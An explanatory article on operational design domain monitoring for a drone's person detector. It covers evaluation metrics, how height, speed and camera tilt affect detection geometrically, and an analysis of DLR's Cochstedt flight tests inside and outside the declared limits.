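# Operational design domain monitoring for a drone's onboard object detector: how altitude, speed and camera tilt change detection performance

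## What an operational design domain is for a drone's detector

A drone or air taxi that lands without a pilot at the controls has to check that nobody is standing on its landing site. It can do this with a downward-facing camera and a neural network, the detector, which draws a box around each person it finds in the images. The detector learned the task from example images, and its developers can be confident in it only under conditions like those in which they trained and tested it. These conditions form its operational design domain (ODD), which typically includes a range of heights, a top speed, and a limit on how far the camera may tilt from vertical. An ODD monitor is software that checks during flight whether these conditions hold.

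The German Aerospace Center (DLR) built and flew such a system. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a drone represented an air taxi approaching a vertiport, the landing pad for such aircraft, and mannequins represented people. If the detector finds a person on the pad, the aircraft has to abort the landing and, for example, fly to another vertiport. The monitor was not yet connected to the autopilot, so its output appeared on a video stream for an operator on the ground.

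### From image to boxes, and from boxes to scores

A detector processes one image at a time (1280 by 960 pixels in DLR's case, up to 15 times a second) and outputs a list of boxes. Each box has a position, a size, a label such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers pick a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it and passes the rest to the aircraft.

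To evaluate a detector, someone has to draw the true boxes by hand on a set of test images and compare them with the predicted ones. The two almost never match to the pixel, so the comparison needs a rule for how close is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a person fills a box 20 pixels wide and 40 high, and the detector puts a box of the same size 5 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 15 × 40 = 600 pixels and together cover 800 + 800 − 600 = 1000, so the IoU is 0.6. Torens and colleagues accept a match at 0.5 or above. The same error in pixels lowers the IoU more when the object is small. From twice the height, the person would fill only about 10 by 20 pixels, and a 5-pixel error would leave 100 shared pixels out of 300, so the IoU would be 0.33 and the box would count as wrong.

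A predicted box without a partner is a false positive (FP), here a false alarm. A true box without a partner is a false negative (FN), here a missed person. If TP is the number of matches, then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of reported detections that are right, and recall is the share of real people that the detector finds. Take a test set with four people in it, on which the detector puts out five boxes, listed here from the most to the least confident:

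| Confidence | Match? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the detector reports two boxes, both correct, and misses two of the four people. At 0.5, it reports four boxes, three on people and one a false alarm. Lowering the threshold further adds only another false alarm, because the detector produces no box for the fourth person.

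Average precision (AP) reduces the table to one score by averaging precision over all levels of recall. Each match adds a quarter to the recall, so AP = ¼ × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) ≈ 0.69, where the zero is for the person the detector never finds. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth the precision-recall curve. A number after "AP" gives the IoU a match requires, so the box with an IoU of 0.6 would pass under AP50, which requires 0.5, and fail under AP75, which requires 0.75. AP is useful for comparing detectors because it does not depend on the choice of confidence threshold. But an aircraft flies with one particular threshold, and a detector with a respectable AP can still have poor recall at that setting.

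### Why a missed person is worse than a false alarm

A false alarm keeps the aircraft from landing by itself. Torens and colleagues see no immediate danger in that as long as there is a workable alternative, such as another landing site, help from a pilot, or a safe hover and a second look. But if the detector misses a person, the aircraft lands automatically with somebody in the way. Recall therefore matters more than precision at landing, and it makes sense to set the threshold low and accept some false alarms.

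However, the alternatives can run out, for instance when the battery is nearly empty and the next pad is far away. An attacker could also trigger false alarms at several sites at once and stop landings altogether.

Errors caused by the flying conditions last as long as the conditions do, so taking more images under the same conditions doesn't correct them. DLR's engineers point out that a drone can hover over the site for a few seconds while the detector goes over the scene many times. If a detector found a person in 75% of images, and its misses were independent from one image to the next, it would miss that person in ten images in a row about once in a million tries. But real misses are not independent. A person who is too small in the picture from 80 m is too small in all ten images, however long the drone hovers. This is a good reason to write down the flying conditions and monitor them.

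### From cars to aircraft

The ODD concept comes from automated driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels. SAE first issued J3016 in 2014, prepared the 2021 edition jointly with the standards body ISO, and revised the standard again in September 2026. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, by Torens, Gupta and colleagues, quotes the J3016 definition of an ODD, on which almost all later definitions draw. Under that definition, an ODD is the set of operating conditions that a driving automation system, or one of its features, is designed for. These conditions include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. For example, a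 system that steers a car might have an ODD limited to motorways in daylight.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted this wording and split the idea in two. In the second issue of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA (2024) assigns an operational domain (OD) to the whole AI-based system and an ODD to the "AI/ML constituent", the part that contains the trained model. For the landing task, the OD covers the aircraft with everything on board, and the ODD covers the detector. EASA introduced the OD because aviation engineers already record the conditions for which they design an aircraft, but less formally than machine learning requires. It defines the ODD separately because a description at aircraft level is too coarse for deciding which training images to collect. The concept paper is guidance without legal force, and EASA has since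 released formal specifications for comment.

The term "ODD" can confuse readers who come from the papers on cars. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that carmakers use it for the whole system, which is what EASA calls the OD. EASA uses "ODD" one level further down. The method also differs. Developers of road vehicles build an ODD from scenarios, whereas Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, start from the parameters and the kinds of data that a learned function may meet.

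EASA's definition of the ODD also requires the developer to state the range of each operating parameter, its distribution within that range, and any dependencies between parameters.

A range gives the limits of a parameter, such as an altitude of 20 to 50 m, and the distribution describes how often each value occurs. Two detectors can share this range even if one was trained on images spread evenly over it and the other almost entirely on images taken at 40 m. For the second detector, an image from 22 m is within the range but rare. EASA calls this an edge case, and uses "corner case" for an input that is rare in at least two parameters at once.

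A dependency means that the permitted range of one parameter changes with the value of another. A drone's speed and height are an example. At the same speed, the ground passes through the picture two and a half times as fast from 20 m as from 50 m, so a speed limit that suits 50 m may be too high at 20 m. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes dependencies that follow from physics, like the one between speed and height, from statistical ones that an engineer can only estimate from data. Its example is a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. An aircraft far above or below can still become a threat if the closest approach is a minute away, but with seconds left, only one at nearly the same altitude can, because aircraft can only climb and descend so fast.

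The distinction matters when developers have to show that they tested the whole ODD. Stefani and colleagues divide each parameter into bands, which turns the ODD into a grid of cells, and require at least one test case in every cell. Physical limits can rule out some cells, but a statistical pattern alone cannot. If drone pilots usually slow down near the ground, fast flight at 20 m will be rare in the logs but still possible. Developers can defend dropping that cell only if the certifying authority accepts low probability as a reason. Passing a test in every cell doesn't prove that the detector works throughout the ODD, because one test case in a cell can succeed where the next would have failed. Stefani and colleagues treat coverage as necessary but not sufficient for correct behaviour.

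### The DLR limits

Here tilt means the camera's angle away from straight down, so 0° is straight down and 90° is towards the horizon. DLR's flight tests use the same convention, with a plus or minus sign for the direction of the lean. But *Filling the Gaps* (Rüter, Maienschein and colleagues, 2024), from the same institute, uses an image collection in which 90° is straight down, so its bird's-eye views of "70° to 90°" are tilts of 0° to 20°. Height means height above the ground beneath the drone, which many authors call altitude.

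With that settled, these are the two domains that Torens and colleagues declared for their landing task:

| | Aircraft (OD) | Detector (ODD) | Why it matters to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | People shrink to fewer pixels as height grows |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Fast flight can blur the image |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° | A person looks different from the side than from above |
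| Place | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | The background stays plain and familiar |

The OD also requires daylight and good weather. The camera was fixed under the drone, so its angle changed whenever the drone leaned to speed up or brake. The ±10° limit is an early estimate of how much leaning to expect. Torens, Gupta and colleagues give the same limit as ±10° of pitch (nose up or down) and ±10° of roll (to the side), which allows the camera to point about 14° away from straight down when both are at their limit.

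The detector's operational design domain (ODD) covers only about 4% of the aircraft's when height, speed and camera angle are taken together. This gives an idea of how much narrower a detector's ODD can be, but it is not an estimate of flight time, since a drone does not spend equal time in every possible state. Ideally the two domains would coincide, and the aircraft could use its detector wherever it flies. A narrow ODD greatly reduces the training and testing needed, but somebody has to notice when the aircraft leaves it, which adds to the pilot's workload if the pilot has to do it.

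The ODD's lower height limit is 20 m, so an aircraft descending to the pad leaves the ODD before it lands. The check has to be complete by then. If someone walks onto the pad during the last 20 m of the descent, the aircraft is at a height where nobody has shown that the detector is reliable.

DLR's engineers set the limits from their training data and their own judgement, not from measurements of where detection breaks down. For speed, they chose the range in which they usually fly and had found the first images clear. For the flight parameters, they declared only ranges, each independent of the others, which covers one of the three elements in EASA's definition. This is a reasonable start for an experiment, but a certification case would need more.

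Rüter and colleagues instead started by declaring the heights they wanted, 4 to 103 m. They assumed that real training images existed only up to 70 m and tried to fill the gap with synthetic ones. An ODD can therefore describe either the data in hand or intended conditions that the data do not yet fully cover, and it helps to know which before relying on it.

### Three questions to keep apart

People who write about monitoring often slide between these:

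- Is the drone inside its declared limits?
- Is the image like the training images?
- Is the detector right?

Position and motion sensors can show whether the drone is inside its limits, without anyone looking at an image. EASA calls data outside the range of at least one ODD parameter an outlier, so an image taken from 80 m is an outlier for DLR's detector regardless of its content.

A drone can stay within every ODD limit and still take images unlike those its detector was trained on. On one flight, DLR stuck three layers of transparent tape over the camera lens. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing down, well inside every limit in the table, but its images differed from the training images. EASA's term "novelty" covers part of this problem. A novelty is an input that satisfies every declared parameter but would fall outside the ODD if the developers had thought to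 include another, such as the cleanliness of the lens.

Out-of-distribution input is a broader but imprecise term for an image unlike those the detector was trained on. EASA adds that data from a different time, perhaps under different conditions or in a different place, are likely to be out of distribution. Read strictly, that includes nearly every flight made after the training data were collected. In practice, it is more useful to ask how much an image differs from the training images, and someone has to choose the cutoff beyond which it counts as out of distribution.

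Whether the detector is right about the people on the pad also depends on how easy they are to see, so checking the flight limits and whether the image looks ordinary can't settle it. A person in bright clothing may be easy to find from 55 m, five metres above the limit, while someone in grey on grey concrete may go unnoticed at 30 m in an ordinary image. Monitors rely on the flight state and the image because the true bounding boxes aren't available in flight. Errors can be counted only afterwards, when someone has drawn the boxes by hand, and the count can then show whether errors are concentrated outside the limits.

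## What geometry predicts about height, speed and tilt

When a drone flies outside DLR's limits of 20 to 50 m in height, 10 m/s in speed and ±10° in tilt, some of the effects depend on the detector. The rest depend only on the camera, and anyone who knows its lens and exposure time can calculate them before the first flight.

The numbers here assume a hypothetical camera with 1280 by 960 pixels, the size of image DLR's detector works on, and a lens that covers 60° from left to right and about 47° from top to bottom. The long side of the image lies across the direction of flight. DLR's camera has its own lens, so the numbers illustrate the effects but are not a test of DLR's limits. The focal length is f = 640 / tan(30°) ≈ 1109 pixels. An object w metres wide covers f·w/Z pixels, where Z is its distance in metres along the camera's axis.

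### Height

When the camera points straight down from height H, a strip of ground 2H·tan(30°) wide fills the 1280 pixels. The ground sample distance (GSD), the width of ground that one pixel covers, is therefore

GSD = 2H · tan(30°) / 1280

Each pixel covers 1.8 cm of ground at a height of 20 m, and this width grows in proportion to height. A person 0.5 m across is therefore about 28 pixels wide at 20 m, 14 at 40 m and 7 at 80 m. The number of pixels covering the person falls with the square of height, so the detector has a sixteenth as many at 80 m as at 20 m.

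O'Connor, Smith and James, in *Cameras and settings for aerial surveys in the geosciences*, recommend at least 5 pixels across the smallest feature of interest, and note that practitioners often use about 3. Roth, Hund and Aasen (2018), in *PhenoFly Planning Tool*, trace this rule of thumb to an experiment in which people recognised objects in thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels. The rule would allow the example camera to be used for detecting people from 110 m, but it is based on human eyesight, and a detector trained on people 11 to 28 pixels wide has not been trained on people only 5 pixels wide.

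*Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) uses a formula that leaves the minimum open:

image width in pixels = 2H · tan(field of view / 2) · √(pixels needed / object area)

If a detector needs 100 pixels to recognise a person who takes up 0.25 m² when seen from above, the image must be about 1150 pixels wide at an altitude of 50 m and 1850 pixels wide at 80 m. The example camera meets this requirement up to 55 m. The 100-pixel threshold is made up for this example, and finding the real one requires testing the detector in question.

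Detection depends on the number of pixels that reach the detector, which can be far lower than the number the camera records. Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment*, searched for volunteers on a Croatian mountain with cameras that took pictures up to 5280 pixels wide. Shrinking such a picture to a width of 1280 pixels would lose as much detail as flying four times as high. The team instead cut each picture into overlapping tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, which keeps the detail but means the detector must process about 90 tiles per picture.

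The height in the formula is the drone's height above the ground in view. Roth and colleagues point out that drones usually hold their altitude relative to the take-off point. If a drone flies 40 m above that point and the ground rises by 20 m, a person's image grows from 14 pixels to 28 while the altitude reading stays the same.

### Flying too low

More pixels on a person do not always improve detection. Torens and colleagues expect that their detector may fail below 20 m as well as above 50 m, because it was trained on images taken between those heights. At 5 m, the example camera would show a person about 110 pixels wide, four times as wide as at 20 m.

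Shen, Lee and colleagues (2022) encountered this effect in *Archangel* when they took a small detector trained on ground-level photographs and trained it further on drone images of mannequins. It became better at finding people from far away and considerably worse at close range. They attribute the loss to the added images, which had a higher resolution than the test images and mostly contained small boxes, and so biased the detector towards tiny objects. The lenses probably matter more than the resolution. The mannequin images came from a lens with a field of view of about 120° and the test images from one of 45°, and the software scaled both to the same width. If neither lens distorts, a person at a given distance is about four times as wide in the test images. The loss at close range did not occur when the training set also included computer-generated images from a wider range of positions.

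A height limit is therefore valid only for one lens and one image size. If DLR's engineers replaced a 60° lens with a 30° one, people would appear at the same sizes from 43 to 108 m as they did from 20 to 50 m, so both the lower and upper height limits would be wrong.

Flying lower also reduces the ground area in each picture, so the edges cut off a larger share of the objects in it. At 20 m, the example camera covers 17 m of ground in the direction of flight. About 40% of the 4.5 m cars that are aligned with this direction and at least partly in the picture extend past its top or bottom edge. At 50 m, about 20% do. For people the figure is only 6% even at 20 m, so this is mostly a problem for drones that look for vehicles.

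### Speed

While the shutter is open for a time t, a drone flying at speed v moves v·t over the ground, and every point on the ground smears across the picture by

blur in pixels = v · t / GSD

At 10 m/s and an exposure of 1/500 s, the drone moves 2 cm. This is 1.1 pixels at 20 m but only 0.4 at 50 m. Turning the formula around gives the highest speed that keeps the blur below a chosen number of pixels b:

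highest speed = b · GSD / t

At an exposure of 1/500 s, the speed limit for one pixel of motion blur is about 9 m/s at a height of 20 m, 18 m/s at 40 m and 23 m/s at 50 m. The limit rises by 0.45 m/s for every metre of height because GSD grows in proportion to height. An ODD would have to give the speed limit as a function of height to capture this relationship. A fixed limit of 9 m/s would be needlessly slow at 50 m, while one of 23 m/s would allow 2.5 pixels of blur at 20 m.

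Aerial photographers have long worked with the ratio of speed to height, V/H. According to Brown's *V/H Image Motion in Aerial Cameras*, blur from forward motion became a limiting factor shortly before the Second World War, and camera builders responded by moving the film with the image during exposure. A drone camera without such a mechanism has to be flown slower or higher, or use a shorter exposure.

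The formula leaves open how much blur is acceptable. O'Connor and colleagues pass on a limit of 1.5 pixels. Roth and colleagues want less than half a pixel, because that had worked well when they separated plants from soil in their images. *Minimum time trajectory generation for surveying using UAVs* (2022) leaves the choice to the user, who inspects the finished 3D model and lowers the limit if the model isn't good enough. For the example camera at 1/500 s, the choice changes the speed limit threefold:

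| Height | Up to 0.5 pixels | Up to 1 pixel | Up to 1.5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 4.5 m/s | 9 m/s | 14 m/s |
| 40 m | 9 m/s | 18 m/s | 27 m/s |
| 50 m | 11 m/s | 23 m/s | 34 m/s |
| 80 m | 18 m/s | 36 m/s | 54 m/s |

All of these tolerances come from mapping, not object detection. Lenses also blur the picture a little even when nothing moves. In one example by O'Connor and colleagues, diffraction alone spreads a point of light over about 1.5 pixels, so a motion blur of half a pixel would hardly show.

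A 2 cm smear covers fewer pixels as the drone climbs, but so does the person, so the smear remains 4% of a person half a metre across. From 20 m at 10 m/s, the blurred image still has finer ground detail than a sharp one from 50 m, where each pixel covers 4.5 cm. If detection depended only on how much detail of the person remains, the speed limit would not need to rise with height. It may need to if the detector, having been trained on images with a certain sharpness per pixel, performs poorly on softer ones even when they contain more detail. That is plausible, but only tests on blurred images can confirm it or rule it out.

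Exposure time matters as much as speed, so a speed limit is incomplete without one. O'Connor and colleagues found exposure times from 1/1000 to 1/250 s in published surveys, and a camera on automatic lengthens the exposure when the light fades. If it goes from 1/500 to 1/125 s, the one-pixel speed limit at 20 m drops from 9 to about 2 m/s. Raising the sensor's sensitivity keeps the exposure short but makes the picture grainier, and O'Connor and colleagues prefer a grainy picture to a blurred one.

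The speed in the formula is the drone's speed relative to the object. A car driving at 15 m/s under a hovering drone smears as much as a parked car under a drone flying at 15 m/s, so limiting the drone's speed does not reduce the smear caused by the car's motion.

### Rotation

A drone also pitches, rolls and turns while the shutter is open. *Gyroscope-Aided Motion Deblurring with Deep Networks* (2018) models the movement of the image during an exposure with a formula that divides the camera's sideways movement by the distance to the scene but leaves its rotation undivided. Climbing therefore reduces the blur from flying forward and does nothing for the blur from rotation. If the camera pitches or rolls at ω radians per second, the blur at the centre of the picture is

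blur in pixels = f · ω · t

At an exposure of 1/500 s, rotating the example camera at 26° per second causes one pixel of blur at any height. Gusts and hard braking can rotate the camera this fast when it is fixed to the airframe, as DLR's was. DLR's ODD limits the camera's angle but not how fast that angle changes. A drone that rocks from −10° to +10° in half a second stays within the limits, but its pictures have about 1.5 pixels of blur on average. O'Connor and colleagues consider angular motion hard to avoid without a stabilised mount, and advise a shorter exposure in blustery weather.

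Blur is milder when a drone turns on the spot with its camera pointing straight down, because the centre of the picture stays sharp and the blur grows towards the corners. One of the drones that Dumenčić and colleagues flew could turn at up to 120° per second, which would smear the corners by more than 3 pixels with the example camera. Forward motion and rotation combine differently in each part of the frame, so no single correction can sharpen the whole picture afterwards (*Rank-Aware Quantile Activation for Motion-Robust Crop Segmentation in UAV Imagery*, 2026).

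### Time in view

A fast, low drone also leaves the detector fewer chances. The example camera covers 0.87·H of ground in the direction of flight, and an object that passes from the top edge to the bottom stays in view for

time in view = 0.87 · H / v

At a speed of 10 m/s, an object stays in view for 1.7 s from a height of 20 m and 4.3 s from 50 m. A detector that processes 15 images a second gets about 26 images of the object in the first case and 65 in the second. At a height of 10 m and a speed of 15 m/s, it gets 8 or 9, or one or two if the onboard computer can process only 2 images a second.

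As in a hover, extra chances to detect a person help little if the person is too small in every image, but the angle of view does change a little. As the drone flies over, it sees the person first from one side, then from above, then from the opposite side, at up to 23° from vertical.

### Tilt

When the camera tilts, height stops being a good guide to size. The slant distance to a point on the ground is

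slant distance = H / cos(α)

where α is the angle between the vertical and the line from the camera to that point. At the centre of the picture α equals the tilt, and at the top and bottom edges it is about 23° more or less. With the drone at 40 m and the camera tilted 45° forward, the slant distance runs from 43 m at the bottom of the picture to 109 m at the top:

| Part of the picture | Slant distance | Width of a person | Height of a standing person | Blur at 10 m/s, 1/500 s |
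|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top edge | 109 m | 6 pixels | 20 pixels | 0.1 pixels |
| Centre | 57 m | 10 pixels | 24 pixels | 0.3 pixels |
| Bottom edge | 43 m | 14 pixels | 20 pixels | 0.6 pixels |

Although the drone is at 40 m, people at the top edge of the picture appear as narrow as they would directly below a drone at 100 m. In about two-thirds of the picture, they appear narrower than they would directly below a drone at 50 m, DLR's upper limit. At a tilt of 10°, by contrast, a person's width ranges only from 13 pixels at one edge to 15 at the other. Beyond a tilt of about 67°, the horizon enters the picture and the slant distance no longer has an upper bound.

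An average GSD hides this spread. *Scale-Aware UAV-to-Satellite Cross-View Geo-Localization* (2026) divides the GSD by the sine of the camera's angle below the horizon, which equals the cosine of the tilt as defined here. For 40 m and 45°, this gives 5.1 cm per pixel, which is right for the centre of the picture, but the value ranges from 3.6 cm at the bottom to 9 cm at the top. Inferring height from object size is unreliable for the same reason. *Boost UAV-based Ojbect Detection via Scale-Invariant Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Learning* (2024) groups images by box size as a stand-in for height, and reports an image that was put in the wrong group because a tilted camera can show many small, distant objects even from a low height.

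Tilting the camera helps a detector find people who are standing. Directly below a drone at 40 m, a standing person appears as a head and shoulders, about 14 by 8 pixels. At the centre of the tilted picture, the same person is farther away and only 10 pixels wide, but is 24 pixels tall, with a visible torso and legs. That is roughly twice the area, and the shape is much closer to the ground-level photographs on which many detectors are first trained. Tilt doesn't help with someone lying on the ground, because a body 1.7 m long covers about 47 by 14 pixels from directly above and about 33 by 10 at the centre of the tilted picture if it lies across the line of sight. A tilt that suits a search for hikers walking on a trail may therefore be a poor choice for finding an injured hiker who is lying down.

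Objects can also block the camera's view. A wall 3 m high hides the 3·tan(α) metres of ground behind it, which is 1.2 m at the bottom of the tilted picture, 3 m at the centre and 7.6 m at the top. This hardly matters on an open landing pad, but buildings or trees can hide people completely, and more pixels would not help the detector find them.

Tilting the camera forward does not require a lower speed limit. Brown's equations give a blur at the centre of the image that is proportional to the square of the cosine of the tilt, so a 45° tilt halves it. Only the bottom edge has about as much blur as a camera pointing straight down would have. At 45° and an altitude of 40 m, the camera covers the ground from 16 to 101 m ahead of the drone, so at 10 m/s an object stays in view for 8.5 s, compared with 3.5 s for a camera pointing down. The object is small for most of that time, and a detector that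 needs 10 pixels across a person will detect few people in the first half of it.

### What depends on the detector

Geometry predicts the number of pixels on a person, the length of the motion blur and the angle of view, but not the detector's recall. Given the same image of a person 9 pixels wide, one detector can find the person because its training images included many similar examples, while another misses them.

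Dumenčić and colleagues found that recall can fall sharply with only a small increase in GSD. In flights in July 2024, their detector detected 95% of people at 2.0 to 2.5 cm per pixel, 62% at 5.5 to 6.0 cm, and 14% at 6.0 to 6.5 cm. Between the last two bands, a person who spans half a metre shrinks from about 9 pixels to 8, which is far too little to explain the drop.

When they flew over the same mountain again in October, recall at 2.0 to 2.5 cm per pixel fell from July's 95% to 68% in one search mission and 37% in another. They attribute the drop to a camera the detector had not been trained on and to more varied surroundings, since most of the people in the July images had walked along the same path. The detector had also been trained on images from the July flights, which inflates the 95% figure. A person was equally wide in pixels in all three cases, so under a height limit based on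 GSD alone, all three would have counted as equally safe.

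## Flight tests inside and outside the limits

Flights on both sides of DLR's limits are needed to show whether the limits are in the right place, because geometry alone can't. Torens and colleagues made twelve flights in the first week of October 2022 at DLR's test centre for unmanned aircraft near Cochstedt. *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2023), a conference paper, gave an early account of the project. The journal article with the results below followed in September 2025.

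### The Cochstedt flights

The six-rotor drone carried an industrial camera and an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a compact computer that ran both the detector and the monitor. Certification guidelines call for running the two on separate hardware, but the engineers did not do so in this experiment. Connecting the monitor to the flight sensors required an unstable version of the autopilot software, so the engineers installed two autopilots. One flew the drone, and the other only supplied the monitor with position, speed and attitude.

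The detector was YOLOv7-tiny, a smaller version of a network that finds all the objects in an image in a single pass. Its training images came from HERIDAL, a public collection of aerial photographs from mountain search exercises, and from DLR's earlier flights with a similar task. The article does not give the location of those flights. If they were at the same airfield, part of the detector's success inside the limits comes from training on images of the same background.

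The mannequins stood around two vertiports and a cluster of six containers that represented buildings. Mannequins look very similar to people from above, and using them avoided the risk of the drone falling on someone. Each had a grey base plate that kept it upright and hardly showed against the concrete. The tests don't cover people who are walking, crouching or lying down, because the mannequins only stood still.

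All twelve flights used the same waypoints:

| Flight | Height | Speed | Tilt | Mannequins | Limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 m | 5 m/s | 0° | none | none |
| 2 | 40 m | 5 m/s | 0° | layout 1 | none |
| 3 | 20 m, but 30 m on the way to the last waypoint | 5 m/s | 0° | layout 1 | none |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | 0° | layout 1 | speed |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | 0° | layout 1 | height |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | 0° | layout 1 | height |
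| 7 | 40 m | 5 m/s | 0° | layout 2 | none (power problems ended it after 2 minutes) |
| 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | 0° | layout 2 | none |
| 9 | 40 m | 5 m/s | 45° forward | layout 2 | tilt |
| 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | 45° backward | layout 2 | tilt |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | 0° | layout 2 | height and speed |
| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | 0° | layout 2 | none (tape on the lens) |

### Precision and recall

The camera recorded 6,993 images over the twelve flights. DLR's engineers picked 587 of them at random and drew boxes around the objects by hand. They labeled 684 objects, many of them the same mannequin in different images. Across all these images, the detector's precision was 0.74 and its recall 0.51. The engineers then left out the images taken below 20 m, above 50 m, faster than 10 m/s or at camera angles outside the limits. On the remaining images, precision was 0.96 and recall 0.87.

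Inside the limits, the detector missed about one mannequin in eight and raised one false alarm for every 24 correct detections. Over all the images, it missed about half the mannequins and raised one false alarm for every three correct detections. This large difference supports the idea that a detector does worse outside the conditions its developers chose for it.

How much worse is harder to say, because the article gives no figures for the images outside the limits alone. It also doesn't say how many of the 684 objects were in them. Some of this can be reconstructed. A recall of 0.51 means that the detector found about 349 objects and missed 335, and with a precision of 0.74 it must have raised about 123 false alarms. If a share s of the objects was inside the limits, then

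recall outside = (0.51 − 0.87 · s) / (1 − s)

The table works this out for three assumed values of s. They are illustrations, not measurements:

| Assumed share of objects inside | Found inside | Found outside | Recall outside | Precision outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 179 of 205 | 170 of 479 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 238 of 274 | 111 of 410 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 298 of 342 | 51 of 342 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

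The share of mannequins in the flights inside the limits can't be above about 59%, because recall outside the limits would then be negative. It may well be below half. A picture from 80 m covers four times as much ground as one from 40 m, and a camera tilted by 45° also covers more ground than one pointing straight down, so flights 5, 9 and 10 probably contributed more mannequins per image than the flights inside the limits. In that case, the estimate of 0.15 for recall outside the limits is too low.

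The overall recall of 0.51 also depends on the test plan. DLR sent the drone outside the limits on six of the twelve flights to collect images from both sides. Monitoring would improve recall much less for an operator who rarely leaves the limits. For example, if recall were 0.87 inside and 0.15 outside, and only 5% of the people to be found were outside, recall would be 0.83 without a monitor and 0.87 if the images from outside were discarded. The figures from inside the limits are therefore more useful to other operators than the size of the improvement.

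Two flights complicate the figures a little. Flight 1 had no mannequins to find, so its images can lower precision but cannot affect recall. Flight 12, with the tape on the lens, stayed within the limits for height, speed and tilt, so the rule that Torens and colleagues describe would count its images as inside. But one of their charts contrasts this flight with "flights within ODD", which suggests they may not have done so. If they counted it as inside, recall with a clean lens was probably higher than 0.87, and if they counted it as outside, the tape caused some of the misses there.

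### Missed without warning

Raising recall from 0.51 to 0.87 by discarding images doesn't find a single additional person. The higher figure is the recall in those images where the monitor lets the aircraft use the detector's output. If half of the objects were inside the limits, the monitor would change the outcome for the 684 objects like this:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
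| Found | 349 | 298 |
| Missed without warning | 335 | 44 |
| In discarded images | 0 | 342 |

The monitor lowers the number of people found because it also discards the 51 correct detections made outside the limits. Recall over all 684 people falls from 0.51 to 0.44, but the number missed without any warning drops from 335 to 44. For a landing aircraft, this is worthwhile if the aircraft can respond safely when the monitor rejects an image, such as by handing over to a pilot. If it lands anyway, it is slightly worse off than without the monitor.

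Recall inside the limits should therefore be read together with availability, the share of flight time or of images in which the monitor allows the detector's output to be used, because tightening the limits until only the easiest images remain can easily produce high recall. Torens and colleagues describe this trade-off for the part of their monitor that checks the image itself, which needs a threshold for how unusual an image may be. They don't report availability for the flight limits, and a figure from these flights would mean little because DLR deliberately flew outside the limits.

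For landing, the detector needs to be available only at certain moments. It can be off at 80 m without harm if the drone will have time to search the pad while descending from 50 to 20 m. A gust that tilts the drone beyond 10° at 25 m is more of a problem, because the drone has little height left in which to repeat the check.

Even inside the limits, 44 misses out of 342 are too many for a system that decides on its own whether to land. Taking more images of the pad won't help if a few mannequins, perhaps those whose clothing resembles the concrete, account for most of the misses. Counting misses per mannequin would show whether this is the case, but Torens and colleagues report only a single recall value for all the mannequins combined.

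### Height, speed and tilt separately

DLR pooled the three parameters, so the results can't show which limits are needed. The misses might have come mostly from the flight at 80 m and the two tilted flights, while the fast flights did about as well as the slow ones. In that case, the speed limit would restrict the aircraft with little benefit to detection.

The flight plan would allow a better analysis. Flights 6, 3, 2 and 5 show the effect of height, since they went over the same mannequins at 10, 20, 40 and 80 m, all at 5 m/s with the camera pointing down. Flights 8, 9 and 10 show the effect of tilt, since they differ only in the camera angle. Flights 3 and 4 compare 5 m/s with 15 m/s at 20 m, once the images that flight 3 took at 30 m are removed. Flight 11 has no comparable flight inside the limits, because it was both lower and faster than any of them.

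The comparison of speeds has a second weakness, because a multirotor leans further at 15 m/s than at 5 m/s to overcome the greater air resistance, and the fixed camera leans with it. Flights 4 and 11 may therefore have exceeded the tilt limit as well as the speed limit. The monitor recorded the drone's attitude, so DLR could check this. The article gives neither the exposure time nor the lens's field of view, so readers cannot calculate how many pixels of blur the fast flights had, or how many pixels wide a mannequin was at 80 m.

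Flights 2 and 8 had the same height, speed and tilt but different layouts of mannequins, so the difference between their recalls would show how much recall varies when no flight parameter changes. A drop in recall from 40 m to 80 m counts as an effect of height only if it is clearly larger than this difference.

There may be too few labels to detect small differences in recall. The 684 labelled objects average about 60 per flight with mannequins. With samples that small, chance alone can shift the difference in recall between two flights by up to about 18 percentage points, and by more in practice because the same mannequins appear repeatedly. They are enough to detect a collapse in recall but not a moderate decline. The problem is worse for the fast flights, which covered the route in about a third of the time and so produced only about a third as many images, if the camera recorded at a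 steady rate. DLR also has 6,406 unlabelled images, and labelling them would cost far less than a new flight campaign.

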